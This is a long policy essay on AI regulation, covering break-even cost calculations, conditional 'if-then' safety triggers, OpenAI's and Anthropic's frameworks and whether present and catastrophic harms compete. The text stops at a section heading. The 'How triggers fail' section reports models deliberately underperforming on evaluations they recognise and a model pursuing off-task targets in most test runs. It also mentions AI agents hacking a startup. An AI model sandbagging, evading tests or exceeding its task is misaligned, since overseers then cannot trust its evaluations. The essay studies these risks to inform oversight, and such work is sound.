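Shavell's list helps a government choose between lawsuits and rules, but it doesn't settle whether a risk is large enough to justify acting now. A simple calculation with invented numbers can show what that depends on.

Suppose that rules to prepare for a disaster cost *C* = $2 billion. A disaster that would cause a loss of *L* = $1 trillion is coming with probability *p*, and the rules would avert a share *r* of that loss, say 10%. If the government waits, there is a chance *q* that a clear warning will come early enough for it to adopt the same rules at the same cost and with the same effect.

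If the government prepares now, it pays *C* whatever happens, and the loss that remains is (1 − *r*)*L* if the disaster comes:

expected cost of preparing now = C + p(1 − r)L

If it waits, it pays for the rules only when a warning arrives. Without a warning, it suffers the whole loss:

expected cost of waiting = p[q(C + (1 − r)L) + (1 − q)L]

Preparing now is cheaper when

p > C / [(1 − q)rL + qC]

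With no chance of a useful warning, the rules pay for themselves if the disaster is more than 2% likely, because they cost $2 billion and would save $100 billion. The bar rises as warnings become more dependable, and also as the rules become less effective:

| Share of the loss averted (*r*) | No useful warning (*q* = 0) | Even chance (*q* = 0.5) | Warning very likely (*q* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
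| 10% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 16.9% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 7.7% | 29.4% |
| 1% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 71.4% |

Rules that avert only 0.2% of the loss would break even only if the disaster were certain, because the loss they avert equals their cost. A weak rule can still be worthwhile if it is cheap enough, since the break-even point depends on the ratio of the cost to the loss averted. A disclosure law that cost $200 million and averted 1% of the loss would have the same break-even points as the top row.

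The decision depends heavily on *q*, the chance of a warning. Two officials who both put the risk of disaster at 5% and think the rules would avert a tenth of the loss will disagree about what to do if one expects a 50% chance of a warning and the other expects 90%. The warning also has to arrive early enough for legislators to act. If a law takes nearly two years, as California's did, a warning one year ahead would be too late to count. Faster progress in AI would lower *q* further. But tests like those on Mythos Preview can reveal an ability before anyone misuses it, which raises *q* if legislators then act.

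The same formula applies to harm that is already happening. For ordinary fraud, *p* is 1, so the condition is simply that the rule prevents more harm than it costs. Britain's refund rule meets that condition only if it caused most of the measured fall in losses, so *r* can be disputed even when the harm is already present.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is probably the benefit people lose when a rule slows a useful technology. The economist Gans (2024) points out that there is already evidence of AI's benefits, whereas nobody knows whether its potential harms will occur or whether regulation would reduce them. If the rules also cost society $20 billion in delayed medicines and products, the total cost is $22 billion and the three break-even points in the top row rise to 22%, 36% and 74%. Light reporting duties would probably cause little delay, but a licensing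 system that held back every new model for a year might cost far more than $20 billion.

Rules can also do harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the EU, which regulated crops altered by one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. An AI developer could similarly avoid a computation threshold by getting the same ability from a smaller training run. Suppose a rule has a one-in-four chance of making the loss 10% larger instead of 10% smaller. On average, it then reduces the loss by 5%, and the break-even point with no warning doubles from 2% to 4%.

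The calculation also assumes that every warning is genuine. Some may be false, and a government that reacted to all of them would impose costly rules it didn't need. The calculation treats a trillion-dollar loss as a thousand times worse than a billion-dollar one, though most people would pay extra to avoid a disaster from which a society might not recover. It also ignores who pays, because *L* and *C* are each a single sum.

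Wang and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to assign a precise probability, *p*, to a catastrophe with little or no history. A break-even figure makes this slightly easier, because an official only has to judge whether the risk is above or below, say, 4%. But if respected experts' estimates range from well under 1% to over 10%, the official can't use the formula to choose among them.

A government can also spend money to raise *q*, the chance of a timely warning. Suppose the risk is 1%, which is too low to justify the full rules anywhere in the table. Incident reports and independent tests might raise *q* from 50% to 90%. A timely warning is worth $98 billion here, the $100 billion in harm averted minus the $2 billion cost of the rules. Multiplying that by the 1% risk and the 40-point improvement shows that reporting and testing would be worth up to $392 million.

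### Learning while the technology spreads

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a fuller economic model, in which society learns about the danger over time. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case the sectors using it suffer damage that grows with its capabilities, and some of them can't switch back.

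Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. In the authors' numerical example, society starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, 20 quiet years would bring the belief down to about 8%. A sector should adopt the new technology once this holds:

gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × value lost if stuck

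At the start, the chance of disaster is 1% a year and the chance of being stuck is one half, so a sector should weigh 0.5% of the possible loss against each year's gain. Since a sector has little to gain at first, adoption should be gradual. On the best path in the example, the new technology reaches every sector in about 40 years if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and in almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

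In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows along with the capabilities. In a sector where the damage would be three times output, the paper's figures imply that the loss from being stuck is about 190 times the sector's current annual output at the lower growth rate and 1,050 times at the higher one. Much of that jump comes from discounting. The model reduces the value of future output and damage by 4% a year, and growth of 3.8% almost cancels the reduction, so damage generations from now counts nearly as much as damage today. The 60-year figure is therefore an illustration rather than a timetable. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster, though still gradual, adoption.

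Acemoglu signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, according to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*. His signature is a reason to look closely at the assumptions behind the mathematics, though it doesn't undermine the mathematics itself. Acemoglu and Lensman list several of these assumptions themselves, including that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn by using it, some early adoption is worth the risk. Gans takes a similar view in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, where he recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause, to identify harms while it is still possible to limit them.

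Like the break-even calculation, the model implies that caution is worth more when people can't undo a mistake, but it supports different rules. Companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The proposed remedies are taxes that vary by sector or a temporary ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors. These are rules on use, so they could keep an unproven AI system out of a power station's control room, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from using it, and they put no duties on the developer. Using the paper to support rules on development requires a further argument that misuse will spread even where lawful use doesn't.

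### Precaution and the demand for evidence

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that a serious possible harm justifies protective measures before anyone has proved it. Its strongest form requires an activity to stop until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against this version in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that stopping an activity has risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids the precaution. A regulator who delays a new drug, for example, protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

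The restriction on Mythos Preview, which also held back defenders, is an example of what Sunstein meant. But he accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. His criticism therefore applies strongly to a general ban or a license requirement for every AI system, and much less to inexpensive duties on a few frontier developers.

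Opponents of early rules, such as Perault, appeal to evidence more often than to Sunstein. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is irreplaceable but argue that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. The risks that are easiest to document get attention first, and in AI this means fraud gets attention before catastrophe. Casper et al. add that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985.

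These precedents are a good reason to ask whether people who demand more proof have money at stake, as a16z does, but they don't show that the demand is wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was disputing it. The evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is much weaker, and someone with no financial interest could reasonably ask for more.

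Casper and colleagues mainly recommend that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks. This recommendation doesn't depend on the comparison. They set out 15 goals for it and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more. Their recommendation is the case for spending money on *q*. It also answers a circular argument that otherwise favors developers, in which the state can't require tests without evidence of danger and can't get that evidence without tests.

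The people who defend evidence-based policy mostly accept this. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers argue that scientific understanding should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. One of them is Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology. Wang and colleagues report that Bommasani and colleagues have also called for plans that match possible future conditions, such as a particular AI capability, to suitable responses. Such plans come close to rules written now that take effect later.

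The remaining dispute is over what developers should have to do until the evidence is available. A legislator can justify requiring reports and tests because they produce evidence. An audit is harder to classify, because it both produces evidence and enforces a safety standard. Suspending a model or requiring a license goes well beyond gathering information, and needs a separate argument that the danger is serious enough to justify it.

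### When a rule should target the technology

Wang and colleagues offer a test for such an argument. They generally want laws to regulate what people do with AI and the consequences, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that a rule about the model itself tends to be broad but shallow. They also doubt that testing a model by itself can reveal the harm it will do, since much depends on who uses it and how. They would allow a rule based on a technical feature, such as the computation used in training, only under three conditions:

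1. A rule that doesn't depend on the technology is demonstrably impractical.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and results from the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it may do.

Payment fraud mostly fails the first condition, because refund rules work whether or not the scammer used AI. A law aimed at cloning software has to achieve something those rules don't. Sexual images that imitate real people may meet the condition. Wang and colleagues suggest that image generators might have to block them, because software produces them instantly and cheaply, and in such large numbers that they are hard to find and remove afterwards.

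Biological weapons are the difficult case. The harm would be severe and irreversible, and prosecuting the attacker afterwards would do little good. But an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, and governments already control some of these through rules that don't mention AI. Wang and colleagues think the physical obstacles probably remain even if AI makes the knowledge easier to get, but they warn that AI might find a way to make a weapon from materials nobody controls. The need for a rule on AI development therefore depends partly on how well the controls on materials and laboratories work, and a legislator worried about this risk should also consider strengthening those controls.

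The second condition doesn't settle what counts as evidence. Wang and colleagues want the harm to be "plausible and evidence-based", yet they accept that nobody can put a reliable number on a catastrophe. Counting only past damage would block every rule against a first catastrophe, but accepting any worrying story would allow almost any rule. Measurements of what a model can do are better evidence than a story, and regulators can have them before any damage occurs. The British AI Security Institute's simulations, for example, gave it some evidence of how dangerous Mythos Preview was without anyone having been attacked.

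Wang and colleagues add that lawmakers who use a technical threshold should plan from the start to revise it, and not only by changing one number. The FRONTIER Act falls short of this because regulators could raise its computation threshold but not lower it.

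## Can stricter rules be written now and switched on later?

A *conditional rule* imposes stricter duties only once a stated event or measurement occurs, so legislators who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could still vote for the same rule. Those who expect danger soon get protection in time, while those who doubt it expect the duties never to begin and developers to pay for little more than testing. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier helped METR develop the idea, made this case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or even development until they are.

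Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The *tripwire* is a model whose advice could give an amateur a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon. He has in mind a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10%. The developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get the advice out of it, and would have to store the model's weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions shouldn't release or keep the model.

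Testing directly whether a model has reached the tripwire would mean asking amateurs to make a weapon, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with the duties beginning when tests show that a model is near the tripwire.

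He doesn't recommend the method for every risk. Harms that build up through many small incidents, as those from most fraud do, may be too hard to anticipate, and he thinks governments may handle them best by noticing and reacting. In 2024 he also thought it was too early for lawmakers to prescribe particular commitments, but he expected that they might be able to after about two years of practice, which would be now.

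### A draft rule for cyberattacks

A conditional rule needs a trigger, someone to measure it, a duty, a deadline and a way to lift the duty. Here is an invented rule for models that can break into computer networks:

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Without human help, the model takes full control of a simulated, defended company network in at least 8 of 40 attempts |
| Who measures | A government testing center, before release and every three months afterwards, with the model's safeguards switched off |
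| Duty | The developer offers advanced hacking functions only to vetted security staff, protects the weights against criminal groups and tests its agents without an internet connection |
| Deadline | Seven days for work inside the company; before release for everything else |
| Lifting | A retest on unfamiliar networks, due within 14 days if the developer asks, shows that the first result was wrong; or outside experts fail to get past the developer's safeguards |

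Suppose legislators want to restrict a model that succeeds 30% of the time and leave alone one that succeeds 10% of the time. The trigger, at 20%, lies halfway between. Luck can still mislead the testers, but the chance of that falls quickly as they make more attempts:

| Trigger | Chance of restricting the 10% model | Chance of missing the 30% model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 attempts | 7% | 38% |
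| 8 of 40 attempts | 4% | 6% |
| 6 of 40 attempts | 21% | 1% |

Making more attempts is cheap. The British AI Security Institute estimated that one long attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 40 attempts would cost $3,400.

Now suppose Alder, the invented developer with $800 million in yearly sales, has a model that succeeds in 9 of 40 attempts. Its engineers suspect the model saw a solution to a similar exercise during training, a problem Karnofsky also mentions. The testing center builds new networks, the model succeeds in only 2 of 40 attempts, and the restrictions end after two weeks. If a tenth of Alder's sales depend on the restricted functions, the false alarm costs it about $3 million. A rule that stopped all its sales would cost ten times as much.

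A missed warning is harder to repair. Say the model succeeds in 3 of 40 attempts in March, and Alder releases it. In May its customers connect it to better software tools, and its real success rate rises to 35%. The June test will probably reveal this, provided the testers use the same tools, but criminals have had several weeks with the model by then. Alder can still restrict its customers' access. If it had published the weights, it could do nothing, so an open-weight release needs a lower trigger or a more demanding test beforehand. (Karnofsky adds that open models have large benefits, so some risks may justify stricter security for closed models without justifying a ban on open ones.)

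A miss costs more than a false alarm, which is a reason to set the trigger low. Lowering it from 8 successes to 6 produces more false alarms but fewer misses. If harmless and dangerous models are equally common and a false alarm costs $3 million, the lower trigger is better whenever a miss costs more than about $11 million on average.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI has had its own conditional rule since December 2023. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it doesn't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model also needs sufficient safeguards during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds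 of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all Astra agents for risky actions. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

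OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a program for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. Everyone else got a version with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

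The trigger worked fairly well. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, as a buffer requires, and told the public. The process for lifting the restrictions was weaker, because OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were sufficient, and the framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently". In tests with wording designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but other safeguards would still have to catch the roughly one request in 12 that Astra didn't refuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. It also called the Critical threshold for cyber "extremely high".

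OpenAI has changed the rule as its models have approached it. The 2023 version allowed further development only if a model's risk, after safeguards, scored "high" or lower. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether the safeguards are sufficient. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that many of the thresholds date from 2023. Thresholds that old probably need revising, but a company that revises a threshold as its models cross it can also make the next one easier to meet.

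In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Such a condition is better than a fixed end date because work resumes only when the problem has been dealt with. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Every model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers.

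The threshold doesn't account for all of this. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. That break-in seems to have delayed OpenAI's work at least as much as the measurement did.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development or release if its safeguards weren't ready for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with safety roadmaps and risk reports (Mehta 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, but Mehta still treats the pledge as gone.

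Karnofsky anticipated that a company pausing alone might lose customers to a less careful rival, so he suggested that voluntary commitments include an escape clause for when someone who ignores them is close to building a better model. Several companies are now close to the frontier, so such a clause could apply most of the time.

Anthropic will extend its six-week delay in training its next model if it isn't satisfied with its security progress by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). This is a small-scale conditional rule, although Anthropic alone will judge whether it has met the condition. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained advanced model for research on later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei, its chief executive, wants the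 law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei asked Congress for a similar rule that would bind everyone. His proposal would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Dropping the pledge is compatible with seeking a law, because a law would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, at least within the United States. But asking for a law that may never pass is also much easier for a company than keeping a promise.

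OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. It suggests a series of shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It favors *perplexity* as the main measure, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor the model.

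Perplexity has an advantage over most tests because it is hard to saturate. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal doesn't settle how it would be enforced.

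### Updating and ending public rules

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, so if a plan says that a rule applies past a certain threshold, the state can enforce it. But a developer can change its plan, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices match the California law and the EU's code of practice.

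Governments also differ in how easily they can change their thresholds. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's computation threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Under the FRONTIER Act, regulators could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

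A general power to update rules is weaker than a conditional rule. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, urges governments to establish safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities evolve. Unless the law states which measurement triggers which duty, officials will have to argue for each new duty from scratch, probably against richer developers.

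A *sunset* is a date on which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. The House discussion draft of June 2026 had a three-year sunset. If Congress deadlocks over renewal, a sunset on developers' duties ends the protection, while a sunset on a ban on state laws lets the states act again. Three years is a long time to keep a bad rule if capabilities double every four months, so a sunset can't replace the power to adjust a threshold in between. Renewal could instead depend on a measurement, for example if audit requirements lapsed only after independent tests had found no model near the trigger for two years.

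### Borrowing from bank regulation

Mehta proposes a system modeled on the banking rules that governments adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Under those rules, regulators can make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. In Mehta's system, developers would need stronger safeguards when AI capabilities surged, and could relax them when progress slowed. The requirements would apply first to models that companies use internally, which are often their most capable.

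One of its three measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

*C* is the effective computation used in training. *A* describes how independently the model can act, and *R* describes how far its effects could reach. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1 set by the most extreme system in the industry. If a company moves a model from an isolated test, where *R* is 0.05, to products that raise *R* to 0.5, the score rises tenfold. A threshold based on training computation would not reflect this change, because the company has not retrained the model.

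The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to testers with less independence or access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours count as 200 if the tester can only send the model questions, but count in full if the tester has full access to its internals. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A high-risk or poorly tested model would need tighter isolation, more audits and a slower release.

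These scores would rise and fall gradually, based on the previous weeks or months. Mehta thinks this gives companies less reason to stay just below a threshold, or to hide progress that would take them over it. But a dangerous result on a test named in advance would tighten the controls immediately.

The plan is untested and would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests two US agencies to run it, but neither has the power to demand reports. Mehta also concedes that the scores would be estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance. Banking supervisors can audit a bank's accounts, but there is no equivalent record of what a model can do.

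### How triggers fail

A trigger is useless once every new model gets full marks on the test behind it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attack code for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Regulators could build new tests too, but they will sometimes be late. They could also adopt a "cannot rule out" standard like the one OpenAI applied on 7 August, so that the duties apply when a test can no longer show that a model is safe. Developers would then have a reason to help build harder tests, although they would also face more false alarms.

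Developers who grade themselves can choose convenient tests or interpret doubtful results in their own favor. Banks could do the same when they used their own models to calculate how risky their assets were, so regulators set a floor. A bank can't use a figure for its risk-weighted assets that is below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $40 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests a similar floor for AI, with developers publishing both figures. A government test, as in the draft rule above, would leave developers even less discretion, but it requires staff who can get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model.

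Independent testers can't fully solve the problem of models that behave differently when tested. Mehta cites research in which leading models deliberately did worse on evaluations they recognized, a behavior known as *sandbagging*. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a simulated environment with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that had recognized the test would have produced it too. Testers can look for signs of such recognition in a model's written reasoning, which is one argument for making monitorability a condition of further progress. Records of ordinary use also help, since a model can't easily underperform there without disappointing its users.

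Using several triggers reduces the chance that one bad test hides a danger. If three unrelated tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But false alarms also rise, from 5% to 14% if each test has a 5% rate. The chance of missing a dangerous model would be higher if the tests share a weakness, and a model that deliberately underperforms could defeat all three. A sensible set of triggers would therefore include different kinds of evidence, such as a laboratory test, a serious incident and a rise in misuse.

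Rules can also take effect too late. A test on the day of release comes after months of internal use, and the July break-in happened during a test. The remedy is to measure a model's capabilities during training and have the rules take effect well before those capabilities become dangerous. OpenAI and Amodei now both propose parts of this.

A trigger could also be met without anyone acting. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the triggers people would have written in 2020, such as a model appearing to deceive its developers. It argues that models have since met all or nearly all of them, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody had agreed to those triggers, and people may reasonably have learned since 2020 that some of the behavior is less dangerous than it sounded. But companies will be able to use that second reason as an excuse to ignore any trigger written today.

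A law can make that excuse harder to use. If the duty begins automatically, officials have to act and explain themselves to lift it, whereas they can stay silent if the law only gives them the power to impose it. Mehta proposes a weaker measure, a public index of how fast capabilities are rising, which regulators could depart from only if they gave their reasons.

Neither design helps until legislators pass it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to try to legislate once they control Congress in January, though the White House may resist. Legislators who doubt the danger have been promised a rule that will place little burden on them if they are right. After Astra, they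 have reason to suspect that a cyber trigger would activate the rule on the day the law took effect, which makes it harder to persuade them to accept the compromise.

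## Do the two approaches compete, or does each help the other?

Critics of the preparatory approach often say that warnings about a future catastrophe distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Present harms could also distract from preparation, since scams and deepfakes are easy to understand and might take up the time legislators need to prepare for something worse. Either complaint may refer to what the public worries about or to how officials divide their time and money. There is much better evidence on the public than on officials.

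### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments to test whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Participants read news headlines that warned of catastrophe, described present harms or emphasized AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. Hoes gives the total sample as 10,800 in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. That is about 3,600 people per experiment, probably enough to detect all but a small fall in concern.

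The experiments can't show whether discussing long-term risks distracts officials from present ones. A survey respondent can be very worried about every risk, but a committee chair with time for one hearing has to choose its subject. Participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, which is very different from following years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

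Emphasizing present harms may even be the better way to win support for preparing for more powerful AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with anything in their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, so they were partly studying their own methods.

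But a voter who supports regulation because she fears for her job may want a law about jobs and care little about testing frontier models. The NBC exit poll from November has the same problem. A person angry about a data center's electricity use could say that AI and data centers had strongly influenced her vote without having thought about fraud or catastrophe. Lau and colleagues report that many candidates for state office promised action on data centers and digital surveillance.

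### How experts rank fraud

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

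Dangerous capabilities scored 3.49 on average, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. Cyberattacks and weapons, a single category in the study, also scored 3.49, with a 21.0% chance. Fraud was not among the five most severe risks, so it averaged at most 3.44, the score of the fifth. If companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for dangerous capabilities and between 5% and 10% for fraud.

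Partly different groups rated the two risks, since 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 93 in fraud. All participants also chose their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24. Cyberattacks and weapons came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. Fraud was again outside the top five, though it could have been close behind. One participant chose fraud, along with biased decisions and misinformation, because these harms were already happening.

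The severity scores are a poor guide to how much worse one risk is than another. On the study's scale, losses between $100 million and $10 billion count as "severe", or level 4. The $893 million in AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 would score 4 for financial harm, which is above the panel's average for dangerous capabilities. Participants may have rated single incidents, or only the harm AI adds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

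Even with a perfect ranking of dangers, a legislator couldn't decide what to do first without also knowing which precautions work and what they cost, which the study didn't examine. A cheap measure that prevents a lot of fraud may be a better use of a legislator's year than an expensive one that barely reduces a larger risk.

The panel didn't divide responsibility the way the two approaches do, either. It held developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all 24 risks, and not just the catastrophic ones. One participant objected, much as a16z does with its hammer, that if knife makers had to answer for stabbings they would sell only blunt knives. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. (Banks would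 gain if more of the responsibility for fraud moved to developers.)

### Measures that serve both aims

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue that there is no need to choose between the two approaches. Rules against present harms give legislators something to amend when a new danger appears, which is easier than starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe brings money and political support from people who wouldn't otherwise care about discrimination or privacy. They add that some measures address both present and future harms. *Red teaming*, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would, can reveal both toxic answers and dangerous knowledge.

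Their article mainly covers discrimination, privacy and jobs, with little about fraud. They also don't fully support their claim that there is little reason to think addressing one kind of risk will impede work on another. The claim is easier to judge by looking at one measure at a time.

Security hardening probably does the most for both approaches. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, neither today's criminals nor more capable future models can exploit it. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would also have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The 2015 act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. These measures do little for someone who falls in love with a scammer and sends him her savings,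 because the scam doesn't depend on a software flaw.

*Whistleblower protection* also helps both approaches, at very little cost. An engineer at a voice-cloning company may know that her managers ignore complaints about scammers, and an engineer at a frontier laboratory may know that his managers skipped a test they had promised. A law protecting employees who report serious harm from AI could cover both engineers. California's SB 53 covers only the second. Utah's failed HB 286 would have let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast, but it too mainly concerned large developers.

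*Incident reporting* could serve both approaches, but only if legislators design it to. Frontier AI laws require a quick report on a single serious event. Fraud consists of thousands of small events, and a report on each within 72 hours would overwhelm officials. A voice-cloning company could instead tell the government every three months how many accounts it had closed for fraud and what the scammers had been doing. Banks could use the patterns, and researchers would have some of the evidence on AI's share of losses that the FBI's figures don't provide. One office could receive both kinds of report but would need a different form for each.

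Liability is less useful than Tokson and colleagues suggest. They expect that making companies pay for harm from products such as self-driving cars would encourage careful testing more generally. That is plausible for accidents whose damages a company can afford to pay, but not for catastrophes. In an ordinary scam, a bank may be better able than the AI company to prevent the loss.

Technical staff can help with both approaches, since someone who knows how to get past a model's safeguards can test a frontier model or explain a deepfake to a jury. Hiring such people adds a skill that both approaches need, but the two still compete for staff time.

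### Where they compete

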